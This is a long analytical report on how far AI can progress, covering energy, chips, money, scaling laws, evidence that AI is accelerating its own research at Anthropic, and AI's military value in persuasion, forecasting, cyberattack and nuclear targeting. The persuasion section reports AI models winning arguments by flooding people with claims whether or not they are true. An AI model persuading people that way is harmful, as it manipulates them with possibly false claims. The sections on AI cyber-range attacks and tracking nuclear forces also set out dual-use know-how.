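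The simulation repeatedly drew a value for each quantity from a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The typical result put the limit at about 200 times the H100's efficiency, though it could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Chips of this type have been doubling in efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace they would reach a 200-fold gain in the mid-2040s.

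The 200-fold limit is an engineering ceiling. It assumes that chips keep memory and logic separate, send signals along ordinary wires and discard the energy stored in each transistor when it switches. Lithography experts in the 1970s also based a limit on their industry's usual practices, but Ho and colleagues list their assumptions and show how uncertain these are.

Landauer's bound sets a physical ceiling only on computing that erases information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it would not need to erase any. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way round the bound and says there is no known fundamental limit on the energy it could save. Engineers would have to redesign chips from scratch to build such a computer, and it would save the most energy when it ran slowly.

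A firm limit on efficiency would set a minimum price for each calculation, but it would not stop anyone from building more powerful AI. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Cheaper manufacturing can still cut most of the total, after which electricity will make up most of the remaining cost.

### Power, chips, data and money

An owner who can't make chips more efficient can run more of them. AI companies have done this on a huge scale, mainly for training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures gathered in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), although companies have published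 little about it since 2024.

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has been doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, according to *Data Insights*, a series from the AI research group Epoch AI. If training compute grows faster than that, each big training run takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so final runs could take a larger share. But moving all of it to a final run would provide only about a year and a half of growth in training compute at the usual rate.

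Electricity sets a tighter limit. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the power capacity of AI computing had become comparable to New York State's peak demand, roughly 30 gigawatts. World electricity use averages about 3,500 gigawatts. If computing keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, AI's power demand will grow about 2.5-fold a year and match the world's current electricity use by early 2031. Raising efficiency by 50% every year would delay that by only about a year.

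The present rate of growth therefore has to end around 2030 or soon after, whatever researchers discover. The total amount of computing could still keep growing more slowly after that, since countries can go on building power stations. In a study for Google DeepMind, summarised in the *Epoch impact report 2025*, Epoch AI judged that companies could probably overcome the bottlenecks in compute, power and data up to 2030. Google DeepMind has an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the calculation above, because the worst of the shortage would come after 2030.

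Shortages of chips and memory delay AI development. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, one company makes most of the advanced chips, and a new factory takes years to build. When orders jump, buyers wait and prices rise, but the higher prices pay for more factories. Local opposition also causes delays. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If enough places refuse data centres, local opposition could become a political ceiling on AI.

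Human writing is different because there is a fixed stock of it, and a developer who has used the best of it can't order more. Companies have responded by training models on text that other models have written and on tasks that a computer can mark. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text more carefully gives a one-time improvement, while the supply of new practice tasks may be easier to expand, partly because AI can help design them.

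Money is the most likely cost ceiling. A company that triples its spending every year spends 243 times as much after five years, and no investor or economy can keep up with that for long. How soon the money runs out depends on how much the AI earns. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue growing at that last rate would pay for a lot of computing, but the growth would also have to slow within a few years, since four years of it would multiply revenue by about 4,000.

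### What the scaling law limits

If computing keeps growing, the next thing to know is what it buys. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's performance to its size and its training data. The best-known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The other letters are constants.

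The second and third terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but E stays. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the formula gives:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 0.12 |
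| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 0.06 |

The first row is the Chinchilla model itself. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and E, and no amount of compute will take the loss below E.

E is a ceiling on the prediction of text, because it measures the average uncertainty that can't be avoided. A good model can be almost sure of the next word after "the capital of France is", but nobody can be sure after "my sister's name is", because the answer isn't in the text. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla. The exact value of E depends on the kind of text and on the fit. Other researchers who refitted the same data put it at about 1.8.

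E is a floor on a model's loss and does not measure how skilled the model is at that floor. Some text is much harder to predict than to write. For example, an author can multiply two large prime numbers and print the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factorise the product to predict them. Such passages are rare, so learning to predict them would be a remarkable skill but would hardly change the average loss.

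Companies also no longer train models only to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The score depends on whether a proof is valid or a program runs, not on how closely the model imitates a human author. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go this way in 2017, playing against itself without any record of human games, and became stronger than any human player. A floor on the error in predicting human text does not limit skills learned this way.

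Reinforcement learning may well have its own limits. It works best where a computer can easily check answers, as in mathematics and programming. AI companies have also published few scaling laws for it, so outsiders largely don't know how its gains depend on compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the clearest sign that training models to reason has sped up AI progress. The index combines results from many tests into one score, so models can be compared even after they get nearly everything right on the older tests. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn, largely by reinforcement, to work through a problem before answering. Since then, the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year. For models without this training, Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year.

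A steady rise on this index reflects exponentially growing effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or about 15 points for every tenfold increase. The relation has held across many multiples of compute, so there is no sign yet of a ceiling on the index. But the points have no natural meaning, so a 14-point rise could be very useful in one job and useless in another.

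### How fast the methods improve

Increasing training compute about 8.6-fold each year would be expected to produce a gain of fourteen points a year, but compute grew only four- to fivefold annually. Better methods account for much of the difference. Researchers measure these improvements by algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If a new method needs only a third as much compute as the old one, efficiency has tripled.

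Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, as the collection in Cunningham and colleagues shows:

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Gain over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, small models | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Learning to predict text, largest models | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
| Learning to predict text, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 243-fold |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 525-fold |
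| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things and partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually work out how much capability the added compute should have produced and attribute the rest to better methods, so any error in the compute figures distorts the estimate. Gains from better training data also get counted as better methods. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

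The first two rows, from work by Hans Gundlach and others, raise a harder problem. If methods improve faster for large models than for small ones, some of the gain may depend on having the compute to use it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With both at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises as well. In the more usual model, capability is simply A × T, and the same improvement would multiply it by ten. The truth probably lies between the two. The closer it is to the extreme case, the more a shortage of power or chips would also hold back the benefits of better software.

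### Forethought's estimate of the room left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, tries to estimate how much room for progress remains. Forethought's Tom Davidson and his colleagues Hadshar and MacAskill also discuss these limits in a longer paper, *Three types of intelligence explosion*. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. Software that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result therefore counts as a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude.

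| Where the improvement comes from | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| More efficient chips | about 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, using all the energy the Sun emits | about 14 |

The estimate for chips starts from Landauer's bound, under which one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An 8-bit operation might erase about ten bits, which would put the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips of early 2025 managed about 10¹³, leaving room for 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement. This estimate is generous because it assumes chips can operate right at Landauer's bound. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage needs ten to a hundred times as much energy, which would reduce the room for improvement by one or two orders of magnitude.

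In estimating how far chip production could grow, Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent and assumed it could rise a hundredfold. Covering much more of the Earth with solar panels could then raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by about 300,000, or between five and six orders of magnitude. A little of this growth has already happened, since AI's 30 gigawatts is nearly 1 per cent of the world's average electricity use.

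The software figure matters most and has the weakest support. Forethought started from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹. On these figures, the model would need 100,000 times as many operations as a human to learn as much, so software would have at least five orders of magnitude left to gain. Forethought added four to ten more because AI could learn more efficiently than a brain does, for example from better teaching material, and took the middle of the resulting range of nine to fifteen.

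Each of these steps is doubtful. Nobody knows how to compare an operation in a computer with one in a brain, and the comparison could plausibly be off by a factor of a thousand either way. The assumption about GPT-6 may also be too high. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by outside estimates, and growth of four- to fivefold a year from its release in 2023 would give only 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ by the autumn of 2026. That would make the first gap about 3.6 orders of magnitude instead of five.

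The part beyond the brain is the least certain. It comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In an online discussion, one of the two said he had asked various people to guess at possible improvements and had others review the answers. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the true range should be much wider.

The total of 23 orders of magnitude on Earth is an estimate, from work that Forethought calls a rough note. Even so, physics does not appear to put a ceiling on AI anywhere near its present level. If the software figure were six orders of magnitude too high and the chip figure two, about 15 would remain. At the index's present pace, equivalent to a little under one order of magnitude of effective compute a year, that would allow about 16 more years of progress. Cost, data or the difficulty of the research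 could still stop progress much earlier.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A better AI model can help its developers write software and run experiments for the next one, whereas nearly all weapons, such as missiles, do not help engineers design their successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

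Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not. In most industries researchers have needed ever more effort to keep up the same rate of progress, because they make the easier discoveries first. AI has to increase research effort by enough to overcome this. The nine economists and researchers define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. It happens if:

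r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. The number of index points gained per unit of the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency is c, which is assumed to be 6.5, the same as for compute.

If efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, r is 1, and e has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent a point, for the feedback to sustain itself. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported getting four times as much done with AI. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, since people tend to overestimate how much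 AI helps them. But the average may hide a recent rise.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. If methods improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent in the survey. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the threshold is 18 per cent. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper and work at METR, a non-profit testing organisation, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

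Feedback can also strengthen for a while and then reach a limit in one part of the work. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute. If AI made the first step a thousand times more efficient but couldn't improve the second, total compute use would fall by only about half. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

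*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. It is above 1 if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In this model, the process can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons, such as heavy spending, without any self-amplification. A graph of capabilities therefore can't show by itself whether AI progress is self-amplifying.

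### Evidence from inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but considered that share very uncertain.

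METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rise look larger.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at the time, and investors welcome news that a company's products are improving quickly.

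The result doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's straight line, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any company, while METR included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Zvi notes that the released models alone could be read as a single step up followed by the old rate of progress. A company can also improve faster than the field while catching up with its rivals. The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but the evidence comes from one company and covers about a year.

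### Whether progress will slow

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that much of the recent improvement in AI came from sources that can't keep growing at the same rate. Companies began with very little reinforcement learning, so they could multiply it many times without adding much to the cost of training. Once it makes up a large share of that cost, multiplying it again is expensive. The same is true of running a model for longer before it answers.

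Ord also points out that a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. When it learns to predict text, it gets a correction for every token. In reinforcement learning, it may work through a problem for thousands of tokens and get only a single mark of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit of information. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each mark carries about 0.08 bits on average. Reinforcement learning on long and difficult tasks may therefore need enormous amounts of compute at a time when electricity is becoming harder to find.

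Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text, and has learned from it how objects move and what actions lead to. He thinks a system needs an internal model of the world to plan with, and that predicting words won't produce one. If he is right, language models have an engineering ceiling, though he has a stake in the argument because he has founded a company to build a different kind of system.

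A weaker version of his view has some support. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI models struggled to improve at a hard task by repeating it. Cunningham and colleagues also think progress is more likely to speed up first in narrow skills that are easy to check. But earlier claims that language models could not reason through new problems have held up poorly, and models released since July may do better on this test too.

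Another argument that AI progress may slow concerns the research itself. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, then picks more slowly unless it can reach higher. This would look like a burst of progress followed by a plateau.

People who expect acceleration point out that AI is still doing a growing share of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If the index rose by less than five points between those two models, reported productivity grew by more than 15 per cent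 a point, enough to pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Forecasters have tended to expect less than this. In August 2025, specialists gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8 per cent. Only fifteen months later, METR estimated roughly a doubling at Anthropic, though on a different measure.

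The strongest argument that AI progress will slow is that electricity supply limits the growth of compute, which can't keep tripling every year far into the 2030s. This argument doesn't depend on guesses about intelligence. Better methods could make up for slower compute growth if they work as well on a fixed number of chips. If their benefits depend on ever larger training runs, as Gundlach's results suggest they partly do, progress from compute and from better methods would slow at about the same time.

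## Whether more capable AI stops being more useful in war

AI could stop becoming more useful in war long before a shortage of electricity or money stops it from improving. Nuclear weapons reached this kind of ceiling in the early 1960s, when higher yields stopped making them more useful. AI will reach one if better models no longer help armed forces plan better attacks, find more targets or deceive more people. Because armed forces use AI for so many jobs, it may reach the ceiling in some and never in others.

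### Tasks with a best possible result

A few tasks have a perfect result that nobody can improve on. In 2007 computer scientists at the University of Alberta proved that checkers, or draughts, ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their program can't lose, so a more capable one could at most set better traps for players who do make mistakes.

Nobody has solved chess, which has far more possible positions. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have put the human ahead again. The best programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), a blog post about the limits of prediction. World champions had seemed close to perfect partly because people had nothing better to compare them with.

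War rarely has fixed rules, and both sides can rarely see the whole situation, but some smaller tasks within it have a best possible result. If software already recognises 99 per cent of the tanks in clear photographs, a better model can recognise at most the remaining 1 per cent. The enemy may then hide its tanks under nets or put out inflatable ones, which makes the task harder and the better model useful again.

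Scores on a test can also approach the maximum while the ability it measures keeps growing. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, and the best model at the time scored about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch AI had corrected the problems and reduced the set to 43, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can explain only part of the rise. The test now has almost no room to measure further improvement, although mathematics has plenty of harder problems.

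In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare such tests to false summits, which climbers mistake for the top until they see a higher peak behind. They use the comparison to warn that test scores make people too optimistic about how fast AI is progressing. For the same reason, scores that level off just below 100 per cent are not evidence that AI itself has reached a ceiling.

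### The case for a limit near human ability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many important tasks trained people already do about as well as anyone could. Computers beat people at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, which people are bad at. Most work doesn't depend on that kind of speed. In some of that work, they think, most of the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, which no amount of skill can remove.

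In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on what people can do. Chess players are limited by how fast they can calculate, doctors by what medical research has discovered, and writers by the task itself. He told EFF, a digital rights group, that he doesn't believe in a "magic piece of text" that could persuade people of something they never wanted to believe. The limit on doctors seems the least permanent of the three, because AI that helped with medical research could raise it.

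The essay makes two testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit they can't say exactly how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has dynamics of its own. But armed forces forecast what their enemies will do, and try to persuade enemy soldiers to surrender and enemy officials to spy for them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting and persuasion in general, AI's ceiling in both is close to what skilled people can already do.

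Critics reject this. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the essay's claims, including the idea that AI progress has strict "speed limits". *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, but the evidence from 2026 is more mixed.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

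In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

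| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by only about one point, which could be chance. (The last row of the table compares them with AI in the second experiment alone. By that comparison, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching.) None of the 275 people who argued against AI in the first two experiments did better than AI's average.

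AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

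In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by about 21 pence a person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that people are already near the limit in persuasion, since professional fundraisers raised less than a third as much as AI. They don't refute the narrower prediction that AI would not be much better at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

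Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI won by writing faster rather than arguing better, so its advantage is like the one it has in chess. Persuasion would then be one of the few tasks in which they thought speed matters.

However, more speed may soon stop helping. AI's effect grew by about 4 points when it made three times as many claims. If that pattern continued, the AI would need to make more than 100 claims in a conversation to gain another 4 points. A typical adult already needs over a minute to read a 294-word reply, so readers would run out of time before the AI ran out of claims.

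Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to read what a stranger wrote. A soldier in a trench or an official with access to secrets would have to keep reading enemy messages for months, and would risk punishment by acting on them. No experiment has tested whether AI can persuade people under those conditions.

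### Forecasting

The forecasting prediction has held up slightly better so far. Metaculus, a website where people and AI programs forecast the same events, compares them on a scale that sets OpenAI's GPT-4 model at zero. Astral Codex Ten gives these approximate scores:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50 per cent every time | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best general-purpose AI model | 20 |
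| Combined forecast of many people | 25 |
| Best AI program built for forecasting | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

An earlier post on the same blog, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), estimated that AI was gaining about 0.9 points a month, a rate at which it would match the professionals around the end of 2026. The estimate extends an old trend and adds an allowance for programs built for forecasting, so it may be off by several months either way.

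Results from direct competition are similar. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people came first and second and an AI program came third. Luck strongly influences the results of such a short contest. Partway through the summer tournament, one program from the company behind the third-place entry had dropped to about fortieth place.

AI matching the best people would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that it will stop at about that level. A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves helped run gives a reason to agree with them. It found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting American football games and cinema takings. Most of what the models missed may therefore have been due to chance.

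Football is an odd guide to world events, because its organisers work to keep teams evenly matched. The gap appears in the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the football study, the markets improved on simple guessing by 0.04. On Metaculus, where most questions concern world affairs, professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13, about three times as much as the football results would suggest is possible. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

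Astral Codex Ten tries to estimate how much better than the best people AI could become at forecasting, assuming that the improvement will be as large as those from earlier advances. By this estimate, when a market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54 and 62 per cent. The author calls some of this napkin maths, and he thinks it more likely than not that AI will become much better than human forecasters.

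A gain of 4 to 12 points would help a general judge whether to expect an attack, but it would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Enemies also try to be unpredictable by hiding their preparations and sometimes changing their plans at the last moment, so military forecasting may be more like forecasting football than forecasting elections.

The value of a forecast also depends on who else has it. One developer claimed that his program had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. He didn't expect it to repeat that success, because it had already taken the easy money and rivals had begun using similar programs.

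### Cyber operations

The same is true of cyberattack, where a model's success depends on how well the other side defends itself. AISI measures the attacking side on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Taking over a range that imitates a company's network requires dozens of steps in the right order. During 2026 the best models went from completing some of these steps to completing all of them in some attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend.

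Once a model always finishes the sequence, the test can no longer measure improvement, as nearly happened with GPT-6 Astra on the mathematics problems. The model would still have room to improve in real operations, where defenders watch for intruders and respond to them. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, so its results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-guarded network.

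Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so better AI remains useful to each side as long as the other keeps improving.

This contest could end in two ways. First, defenders could remove the flaws that attackers exploit. Software engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its designers specified, which leaves an attacker no programming errors to find. They have done this mostly for small programs, but AI could make it practical for large ones. Attackers would then have to rely on stolen passwords, bribed employees and mistakes in the specification itself. Second, attacks could reach the limit of what they can achieve, because even a perfect attacker can do no more damage than the opponent's computers make possible. An army can lower that limit by keeping its most important equipment off any network.

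### How much faster planning would help

AI can speed up thinking much more than it can speed up the movement of heavy equipment. Suppose an air force needs ten hours for an attack. Planning takes three of them, or 30 per cent. Finding the target, loading the weapons, flying there and checking the damage take the other seven. If AI makes planning s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 ÷ s)

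| Speed of planning | Length of the whole attack (hours) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times as fast | 8.5 | 1.18 |
| 10 times as fast | 7.3 | 1.37 |
| 100 times as fast | 7.03 | 1.42 |
| Instant | 7 | 1.43 |

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. A model that plans ten times as fast as the staff provides nearly all of the possible gain in the speed of this attack. Planning has then reached its usefulness ceiling for speed, because no later model can make the attack more than 1.43 times as fast as it was when the staff planned it.

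The ceiling rises if AI takes over other steps. If three of the remaining seven hours are spent searching through satellite images, and AI does that instantly too, the attack takes four hours and the speed-up is 2.5-fold. A small saving can also be decisive. A missile launcher that moves every eight hours will usually escape a ten-hour attack, but it may not escape a seven-hour one.

Faster attacks also use up weapons sooner. A force with 700 missiles that fires 70 a day runs out in ten days. If it works 1.43 times as fast, it fires 100 a day and runs out in seven. After that, it can fire only as many as its factories deliver, which for America's Dark Eagle is at most six or seven a year. Drones are far easier to make, but even Ukraine's reported two million in 2024 came to about 5,500 a day along a long front.

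AI can make each weapon more effective, up to a point. If one drone in five hits its target, perfect guidance would multiply the hits by five. Any further increase in damage would require more drones or a bigger explosive charge on each.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similar argument to question whether a lead in AI would quickly let one country dominate the rest. It cites historical research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Because robotics has advanced slowly, a country with the best AI might not be able to build those weapons much faster than its rivals.

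This argument is more convincing for the next few years than for the next few decades. Limits on production are cost or engineering ceilings, so they can change. AI could eventually run weapons factories and design weapons that are easier to make.

### Whether AI could take away the ability to retaliate

Between nuclear powers, even a large advantage in speed or numbers may not be worth using while the other side can still retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine opponents' nuclear deterrents. The leap in military power would also have to be very sudden, because rivals could match a gradual one. If AI can't remove an opponent's second-strike capability, there would be a limit to what it can achieve, just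 as strategists thought there was a point at which a nuclear arsenal was large enough.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* why some people think AI could remove this ceiling. Retaliatory forces survive largely because submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to find and to track for long enough to hit. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, satellites and radio traffic that human analysts would not connect. Uncrewed vessels could also follow submarines. There are sometimes few targets, since Britain and France often have only one missile submarine each at sea.

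The main physical reason for doubt is that seawater blocks almost all radiation, so submarine hunters have to rely mostly on sound. Suppose a submarine patrols an area of 5 million square kilometres, about half the size of Europe. A sonar with a range of 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so watching the whole area at once would take about 16,000 of them. O'Hanlon thought many of the leading active sonars had a shorter range than that.

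Better software can get more out of each sonar, but with diminishing returns. Averaging independent readings raises the ratio of a steady signal to random noise in proportion to the square root of the number of readings. Detecting a signal ten times weaker therefore takes about 100 times as many readings, and the submarine keeps moving in the meantime. Software also cannot recover a sound that never reaches the sensor.

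Water doesn't protect a submarine in port, however. A hunter that detected it as it left and stayed close behind would never have to search the ocean. The submarine's owner could respond with escorts, decoys or attacks on the vehicle following it.

Mobile launchers on land can move after an attacker has seen them. A launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25 kilometres in the half hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. By then it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometres, about forty times the area that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys by blast and fire. The real search area is smaller because launchers mostly keep to roads. An attacker who could track the launcher until the last moment and steer the warhead to it would need only one warhead. This is why Horowitz and colleagues stress that a disarming strike needs real-time tracking, not just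 better analysis of old pictures.

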